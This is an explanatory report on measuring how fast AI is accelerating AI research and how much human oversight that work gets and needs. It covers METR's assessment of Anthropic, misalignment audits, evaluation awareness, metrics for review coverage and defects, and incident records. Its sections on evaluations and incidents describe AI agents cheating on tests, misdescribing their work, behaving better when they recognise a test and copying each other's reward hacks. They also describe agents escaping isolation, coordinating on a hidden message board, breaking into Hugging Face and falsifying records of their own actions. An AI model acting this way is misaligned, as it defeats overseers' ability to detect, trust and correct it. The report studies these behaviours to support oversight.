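Suppose a company's best method in January removes half of a model's deceptive answers, from 20% to 10%. By July a better method removes three-quarters, but the company has also built a more capable model that starts out deceptive in 40% of its answers, so customers still see deception in 10% of answers. A measure based only on the finished models would show no progress in safety research, while one based only on the methods would not show that the initial rate of deception had doubled.

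A useful measure would therefore report how well safety methods work on both unchanged models and the newest ones. Researchers could keep a few models fixed, test each year's safety methods on them, and then apply the same methods to the newest models to see how much of the benefit remained. They would also need to keep some kinds of failure secret from the people and agents developing the methods, because otherwise a method might remove only the failures in the test. Dividing the result by growth in the ECI would not give a meaningful ratio, since ten points on one scale have no natural equivalent on the other. The measure should instead show whether the failures that remain in new models are becoming less common and less serious.

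There is evidence that AI can speed up part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Safety research is therefore not always harder to automate than capabilities research. When people can define a failure and score it reliably, agents can try many remedies and keep the best, as they do when making code run faster.

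The result is much weaker evidence about the pace of safety research as a whole. Somebody had already identified the ten failures and found a way to measure them, and those steps may be most of the work of fixing a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones, as happened with the training method that Anthropic's agents found in April. Models still do little better than chance on TASTE at judging which safety projects are worth doing. If automation mainly speeds up the repair of known failures, the number of repaired failures could rise quickly while researchers got no faster at finding the ones that matter most. Recording how long each serious failure went unnoticed would help to reveal this.

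## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

Anyone can measure the trend in published index scores, but explaining why the scores have started rising faster usually requires private information, such as how fast a company's training compute is growing. METR had access to such information at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR tried to establish whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI.

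### What METR could see

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and went through internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also supplied its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, along with forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

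The benchmark scores covered unreleased models, and METR knew when most employees first got access to them. Brinsa explains that this let METR put models that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones and avoid the distortions that release dates can cause.

METR did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to. It therefore couldn't check Anthropic's scores by running its own tests, or see how well the models handled open-ended research. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests for data, but METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions.

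METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speedup from AI of less than two times. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. "Less than two" is accurate for 1.97 but would also be accurate for 1.2, and METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

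### The estimate of twice the earlier rate

Most of the METR team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. A gain that takes a year at twice the earlier rate would take about 18 months at 1.3 times and eight months at three times.

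The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The unreleased models affect the shape of the trend more than the estimate. With public models alone, a one-time jump at Claude Mythos Preview fits the data fairly well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding the internal models raises the estimate only from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9. But these models continue the steeper line, which makes a lasting change more plausible than a single jump.

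### What the confidence interval leaves out

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not in the choice of models or the assumptions that turn benchmark results into points on a scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

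For example, suppose a company's best models score 130, 145 and 175 in three successive Octobers. The second year's gain is 30 points, twice the first year's. But the last score depends heavily on how much harder the hardest benchmarks are than the rest. If they are only a little harder, the last model's score might be 162, which would make the second year's gain 17 points, about 1.1 times the first year's. The models are in the same order either way, and both sets of scores might predict the actual test results well.

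Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its newest models, so the recent part of the trend relies on a smaller number of hard tests.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. First, the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their abilities. If so, part of the later rise in scores does not reflect real improvement, and 1.9 is too high. Second, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. In that case, the rivals' scores may have made progress in 2024 and 2025 look faster than it was, and 1.4 would be too low.

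OpenAI's models had begun to improve faster in 2024, well before Anthropic's did, so the industry-wide reference period includes an acceleration that Anthropic's doesn't. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that has fallen behind can double its pace while catching up without moving faster than its competitors did a year earlier.

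None of these estimates covers work that is hard to grade. The index is built from tasks that a program or a language model can score. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), reports METR's caution that the acceleration might be limited to such tasks. The poor results on METR's own open-ended tasks are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

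The index gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which by itself shows little more than that Anthropic sped up. METR's figure of about two also relies on other evidence from inside the company, most of which readers cannot see.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, then without AI's contribution it would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate. Progress is then about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it (2 divided by 1.2). If AI accounted for only half of the increase, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast.

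METR first had to consider whether Anthropic was simply training larger models. Training compute normally has a direct effect on how well a model performs, so faster growth in compute could have sped up capabilities without any change in the quality of the research. METR had Anthropic's compute figures for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, and Chan and Huamani report that METR could "confidently" rule out this explanation. Steady growth in training compute still contributes to progress, but it does not explain why progress has sped up.

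The figures are not public. Anthropic's December disclosures about training compute and better algorithms fit METR's conclusion, but they come from the company METR was assessing.

With training compute ruled out, better methods are the likely cause. A company could find better methods faster by hiring more or better researchers, giving them more computing power for experiments, or making them more productive with AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while others credited AI with letting them try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

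METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, but that AI explained most of it by October 2026. These judgements are compatible because a new training method might raise the pace for a few months and then yield smaller and smaller gains, while increasingly capable agents keep the overall pace high. Readers cannot check whether this happened at Anthropic, because the company redacted METR's reasons for the attribution, as Ajeya Cotra notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

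METR's account mostly covers AI that helps people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic researchers described "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

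### Redactions, a cancelled check and a conflict of interest

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted information. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed the details because they were confidential and could help its competitors speed up.

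METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An estimate of algorithmic progress would be particularly useful to outsiders because it would help show how much progress came from better methods rather than more computing power. It would also be useful to a competitor, so Anthropic's reason for withholding it is credible. METR said the public therefore has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

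METR states that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. This evidence may therefore be no more conclusive than the published part, and another evaluator with the same access might reach a different figure.

Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. It did so before METR had reached any conclusion, so the cancellation is not evidence that the division was embarrassing. But METR lost a chance to find out whether safety research was getting a steady share of resources while capabilities sped up. METR's estimate of the overall pace would not reveal this, because it would be the same whether a company doubled its safety compute while doubling its rate of progress or took chips away from safety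 research to achieve the same acceleration.

METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Declining the offer removes the most obvious incentive to please the company, though the discussions could still have influenced earlier work. METR said that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access in future. Every evaluator that depends on companies for access has this problem, and review by a colleague does not remove it.

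### How Anthropic and others responded

Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about the assessment. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect and responsible scaling officer, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercial secrets that rivals could use to speed up their own research.

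Many outside readers found the assessment alarming. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The argument assumes that models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the growth in capabilities, and the contribution from compute has not changed, algorithms must now advance three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it is due to AI.

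Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple Cobb-Douglas model that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, the speedup of labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep becoming more productive to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore suggests that the current speedup of labour may be about ten times, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

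That is close to the average of 12 times in the informal poll of Anthropic's staff, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But such self-reports are so unreliable that the match deserves little weight. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments has not grown faster than before. If it had grown in step with researchers' productivity, a speedup of two to three times would be enough.

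Mowshowitz found the result grim but unsurprising, and thought that METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. Others had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before the assessment came out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several forecasters then brought their predictions forward. Paul Christiano, for example, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) also calls for an almost immediate halt.

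These forecasts go well beyond METR's finding. They depend on the acceleration compounding, so that each generation of models speeds up the next by more than the last one did. A doubled rate is consistent with the early stages of such a process, but also with a one-time increase in pace from AI. Lorica (2026) is more cautious in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and considers the central finding significant despite the redactions and the wide range of estimates, but thinks it unclear how far it extends to more complex work.

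The most detailed objection concerns the 80% attributed to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute, because they have more ideas to test. One of the researchers METR interviewed said that code was no longer a bottleneck and that only ideas and compute were.

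Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule, which weights labour at 0.55 and research compute at 0.45. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company doubles its research compute in response, the extra productivity multiplies progress by 1.46 and the extra compute by 1.37, for a combined factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% still comes from other causes.

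This assumes that Anthropic could keep adding research compute at a constant cost. In practice, it would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and each additional chip could cost more than the last. But Tadepalli calculates that the cost would have to rise very steeply, about 2.5-fold for every doubling of research compute, to restore AI's share to 80%. The share could also return to 80% if Anthropic were slow to add compute, but only if it had made less than a third of the worthwhile increase after a year. Tadepalli thinks that is very unlikely for a company that depends so heavily on allocating its chips well.

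The objection is good, though it is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and METR's guess of 80% could still be right. If the compute would have grown anyway, for instance because revenue was rising, then AI's share is smaller than METR guessed. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government limited research compute, the policy he thinks his result supports.

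Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, because the figures are private. Anthropic could largely settle that part of the disagreement by publishing its research compute as an index, with October 2025 set to 100. This would show how quickly the total had grown without revealing its size.

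## Measuring how much oversight AI research needs

A company could learn from METR's assessment that its models are improving faster, but not how much of the research behind them needs checking. This need for checking is oversight demand, the first of the two quantities in the oversight gap. It rises when AI systems make more errors, produce more work, affect more consequential decisions or misbehave.

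These causes can have opposite effects. Suppose agents submit 1,000 pieces of work a week and 4% contain a serious error, so there are 40 errors to catch. A year later the error rate has halved, but the agents submit 5,000 pieces a week, so there are 100 errors to catch in five times as much work. If each error also does twice as much damage because the work now feeds into a larger training run, the potential damage has risen fivefold despite the lower error rate.

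A more capable model may misbehave less often and still do more harm when it does. For example, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, it called the model the best-aligned it had released "by a significant margin", but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. This account comes from *Section 4a*, an outside writer's notes on the model's system card (the document in which a company reports a model's test results and risks).

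Misbehaviour is also harder to account for than ordinary error. Reviewers can estimate how common honest mistakes are by checking a random sample of work. But if an agent hides what it has done, its work may look fine even when reviewers check it.

### Misalignment evaluations

Before relying on a model, companies try to measure its tendency to misbehave. In a misalignment evaluation, testers put the model in staged situations and record how often it cheats, deceives people or sabotages its task. Chan and colleagues rate this metric highly feasible because several companies already run such tests and publish the results.

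Anthropic's broadest test is its automated behavioural audit, which runs about 2,300 sessions per model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One AI model acts as an investigator, simulating users and the results of the tested model's actions, and can rewind a conversation to try something else. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another model then scores about 30 kinds of behaviour from the same set of notes.

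Results fluctuated in 2026. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and analysis of its internal activity indicated that it was aware of crossing a line. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5 was its most aligned model so far on the audit, but found a slight regression with Mythos 5.1.

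Meanwhile, Anthropic's assessment of the overall risk rose slightly. In an earlier risk report, it had rated the risk from misalignment as "very low". By September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". An improving audit score is therefore not enough to show that a company needs less oversight.

Staged situations also tend to be shorter and simpler than real research. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, then paused that access after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around it. A test that ends after an hour could easily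 miss this behavior.

METR found a similar weakness when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected that it had missed more. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it was confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

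### When a model recognises the test

METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the result makes it look safer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32% of the tests, the evaluation finds misbehaviour in 7.1% of them. A new model with the same habits that recognises 43% of the tests appears to misbehave only 6.1% of the time. If it recognised 90%, the figure would be 1.9%. The company's models would appear to improve steadily, while the rate in real use stayed at 10%.

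Anthropic has measured a rise in its models' awareness of being tested. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge then scores whether this awareness shaped a concrete choice. It did so in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might take more risks in a test because nothing in it is real.

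Some evidence suggests that the change is in the reassuring direction. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Fable 5.2 an opportunity to cheat in a staged environment, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

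This work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But there was similar cause for concern in the wider benchmark. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs overall, a third of the rate for Opus 5.5, and at first seemed so honest that peralice suspected the graders were wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions. It also cheated on an ordinary coding task that had exploitable flaws but was not designed as a trap.

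Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say when it was aware of being tested, so counting how often a model mentions being tested does not solve the problem. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company acknowledged that awareness might be more common than it believed. Companies could at least run the same scenarios with and without an obvious cue and publish both rates, as peralice did. The rate without the cue might still be too low, because the model may recognise some tests unaided.

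### Cheating that spreads among agents

Misalignment evaluations usually test one agent at a time, but agents in real research increasingly read and build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this affects cheating, using 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The designs and predictions were fixed in advance.

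Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was wrong, so no correct solution could pass them all. The agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests. Those that obeyed could submit a correct solution and fail the faulty test, or point out that the test was wrong. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

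A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the opening round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they read that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them in the record still cheated. Agents probably copied cheats both because they took acceptance as permission and because they wanted a method that worked. Permission alone would not explain why rejected cheats spread. But the label also mattered, since adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

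Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%. Timing made a large difference in a separate experiment with teams. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did so if the record already showed the cheat as accepted.

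A company that tests agents only one at a time can greatly underestimate how much oversight they need. On problems like these, it would expect about 70 cheats from 1,000 agents, but it should expect about 940 if all the agents saw a cheat that had been accepted.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other work. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The habit of cheating also weakened in some conditions. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, and in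 the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

### What an incident record should contain

Records of misbehaviour during real research show how AI systems act outside the artificial conditions of a test. Chan and colleagues propose that companies log each attempt by an AI system to subvert the research process, along with the date, the task, the model and its level of autonomy. Each entry would also include how the company found out, how much damage the attempt did or could have done, and why it happened.

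The same action can call for different responses depending on its cause. If an agent deletes a log after misreading an instruction, the company may only need to write clearer instructions. If it deletes the log to hide a failed experiment, everything else it has done needs checking. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. A record should therefore state whether the behaviour seems goal-directed and how strong the evidence is.

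METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows one way to record severity. It catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and grades each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and for deception. The grades depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so they are directly relevant to oversight demand. Twenty-five cases involved some overreach and some deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

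The total of 44 does not measure how common such behaviour is. METR took 21 of the cases from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI post, which may mean only that Anthropic publishes more detail. METR included only the 18 most interesting cases from its own evaluations, though it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. It also warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more serious incidents. METR has since called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

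### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

The most detailed public record of an incident so far concerns the agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability internally and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around those controls, communicated through an improvised message board and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

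OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on 12 May, during training. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant those findings were. They rebuilt the affected service, and the agents soon re-established the board. A security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, but did not know whose agents were responsible.

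The incident is also hard to count. METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A company could log this as one incident or as hundreds, so any total of incidents needs a rule for grouping related actions.

The agents' reasoning shows that they were mostly trying to cheat on tests they could not pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and refused to take part. Another hesitated, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. Vaid found something similar in much simpler conditions, where the agent faced an impossible task and approval from another source weakened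 a rule it had been following.

OpenAI's disclosure also showed that a count made before July would have revealed little. The company had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both increased during the run. Because OpenAI searched the whole run, this rise is better evidence of a real change than a rise in incidents that staff happened to notice at the time.

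A two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, partly in response to the incident and partly because of separate evidence about Astra's hacking ability. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. OpenAI had also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring, which is only part of the additional oversight, takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

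Even this disclosure has large gaps. METR and Redwood's staff spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. METR had found no effective tampering of this kind in its catalogue of 44 cases. Such tampering is a particular problem for incident counts, which depend on those records.

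### Incidents that nobody detects

A company can count only the incidents it finds. If it knows what share it detects, it can estimate the actual number:

estimated incidents = incidents found / detection rate

If a company finds 30 incidents in one year at a detection rate of 30%, the estimated total is 100. If it finds 60 the next year at a detection rate of 60%, the estimate is still 100. The count doubled because detection improved, and the agents may be behaving no worse. The count could also stay at 30 while the actual number doubled to 200, if agents improved enough at hiding their actions to lower the detection rate to 15%.

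Wider monitoring alone can produce the first result. Suppose a monitor covers half of all agent work and catches 60% of the misconduct in that half. If misconduct is equally common in the other half, the overall detection rate is 30%. Extending the same monitor to all the work raises the rate to 60% and doubles the number of incidents detected. OpenAI's expansion of monitoring in August could have this effect, so a later rise in reported incidents would not by itself show that its models had become worse.

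The amount of agent work matters too. If agents do twice as much work and the estimated number of incidents rises from 100 to 150, the rate per hour of work falls, but the company has 50 more incidents to deal with. The rate is more useful for judging a model's behaviour, and the total is more useful for deciding how many people should be available to respond.

In practice, companies don't know their detection rate, but they can estimate it by staging misconduct under controlled conditions and checking how much of it their monitoring catches. If monitoring catches 30 of 50 staged cases, the estimate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate for that kind of misconduct could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Finding 60 real incidents would then imply a total of about 83 to 130. Real misconduct may also be harder to spot than anything the testers thought of, so the total could be even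 higher than 130.

To see whether incidents are becoming more common, a company could keep an old monitor running alongside each new one. If the new monitor finds twice as many incidents as last year's total but the old one finds the same number as before, the increase is more likely due to better detection than to more incidents. The old monitor would become less reliable as models changed how they reason or learned to avoid it, so the company would need to repeat the staged tests on both monitors.

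## Measuring how much oversight people provide

Besides knowing how often its agents make mistakes or misbehave, a company needs to know how much of their work people check, and how well. This is oversight achieved, the other quantity in the oversight gap. It is easy to overstate because most company records can show that somebody approved a piece of work, but not that the person understood it.

### Review coverage and time

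The simplest measure is review coverage, the share of AI-generated work that a person reviews before the company uses it. For code, the software that manages changes already records who approved each change. Chan and colleagues would also sample analyses of experiments and logs of how agents monitored training runs. They want companies to record the kind of review and how much AI helped with it, because one company may count a quick glance as a review while another counts only a detailed audit.

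Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured coverage in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. For changes with no detectable use of AI, coverage was about 80% both in early 2024, before coding agents were common, and in mid-2026. It was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, though weighting the results by contributor removes that difference. People reviewed far less of the work from accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, where coverage fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

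Although the 80% figure held steady, people seem to be reading much less closely. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose 2.8-fold, or threefold among those with signs of AI use. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing only 10% to 30% more comments in total, spread over about three times as much code. The estimate is rough because the two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean that automated tools had already dealt with the small problems, or that AI code has more lines that need no comment.

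Review time has a similar weakness if a company reports only the total. If 20 people each spend ten hours a week reviewing agents' work and the number of changes rises from 500 to 1,500 a week, the total stays at 200 hours, but the average time per change falls from 24 minutes to eight. Time-tracking software could supply the hours. Bodkin and colleagues suggest checking agent session logs for signs of engagement, such as people questioning the agent's approach or correcting its documentation. They would use these signs to decide which work needs a closer look, since a stable figure doesn't prove that people understand the work.

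### Review as a bottleneck

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck as staff produced more code. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested it on past work and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement. The figure doesn't count false alarms, which matter when reviewers are short of time.

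Some staff describe a more drastic change. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more and thinks researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said Anthropic was at a stage of AI adoption where people step in only when something needs attention. These individual accounts can't be turned into a coverage rate, but they make it doubtful that a formal approval at either company usually means somebody has read the code.

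### Defects before and after release

Defect records are more informative than coverage or time because they show what reviewers missed. Chan and colleagues propose retrospectives in which a company randomly samples AI-generated work and records the level of review, the defects and their severity. The company also records whether each defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release. This is easiest for code. For a scientific analysis, experts may disagree about what counts as a defect, and a mistake may take years to emerge.

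A company could summarise these records as the share of known defects that reviewers caught. If reviewers find 60 defects and users later find 20 more, the share is 75%. But if the company makes it harder to report problems and users report only five, the share rises to 92% even though review has not improved. Recent work also looks better than older work because its defects have had less time to appear. The company could fix this by comparing all work at the same age, such as 90 days after release.

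Comparing levels of review is harder, because reviewers usually get the riskiest changes. Suppose there are 400 risky changes and 1,600 routine ones. Without review, 20% of the risky changes and 2% of the routine ones would cause a defect after release. A quick look catches half of these defects, and a full review catches three-quarters.

| Level of review | Risky changes | Routine changes | Defects after release | Defect rate | Rate if every level had the same mix of changes |
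|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,300 | 26 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Quick look | 100 | 300 | 13 | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Full review | 300 | 0 | 15 | 5.0% | 1.4% |

The fully reviewed changes have two and a half times the defect rate of the unreviewed ones, although review prevented 45 defects in them. A manager who saw only the defect rates might conclude that review was useless or even harmful.

Random sampling removes the bias without leaving any risky change unchecked. The company can fully review a random sample of the 1,300 unreviewed changes and compare their later defect rate with that of the rest. In this example, the rates would be 0.5% for the reviewed changes and 2% for the rest. The company would need roughly 900 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. For risky changes, it could randomly upgrade some quick looks to full reviews. It would also help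 to inspect a random sample from every level of review to the same standard after release, because people find more defects in code they examine more closely.

There is little public data of this kind on AI research. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems could make more errors than people, citing a large 2025 comparison of human and AI code by Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori. At Anthropic, many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. These are opinions about quality, including how easy the code is to build on, rather than measured defect rates.

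Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year earlier, including on the hardest tasks. This could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them. The company could find out which by having experts review a random sample of the sessions in which nobody intervened.

### Actions that agents may take without approval

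A permission list records which actions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Typical entries would be changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model and opening sensitive data. The list would include the default rules and notable exceptions. Chan and colleagues think such lists are fairly easy to compile, because a company that uses agents has to make these choices anyway.

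Requiring people to approve agents' requests may provide very little oversight in practice. An engineer who receives 200 requests in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, even if they do nothing else. The company could publish the median time per approval and the share of requests that people refuse or change. A very low refusal rate might reflect either sensible requests or careless review, so the company would also need to check a random sample of approved requests.

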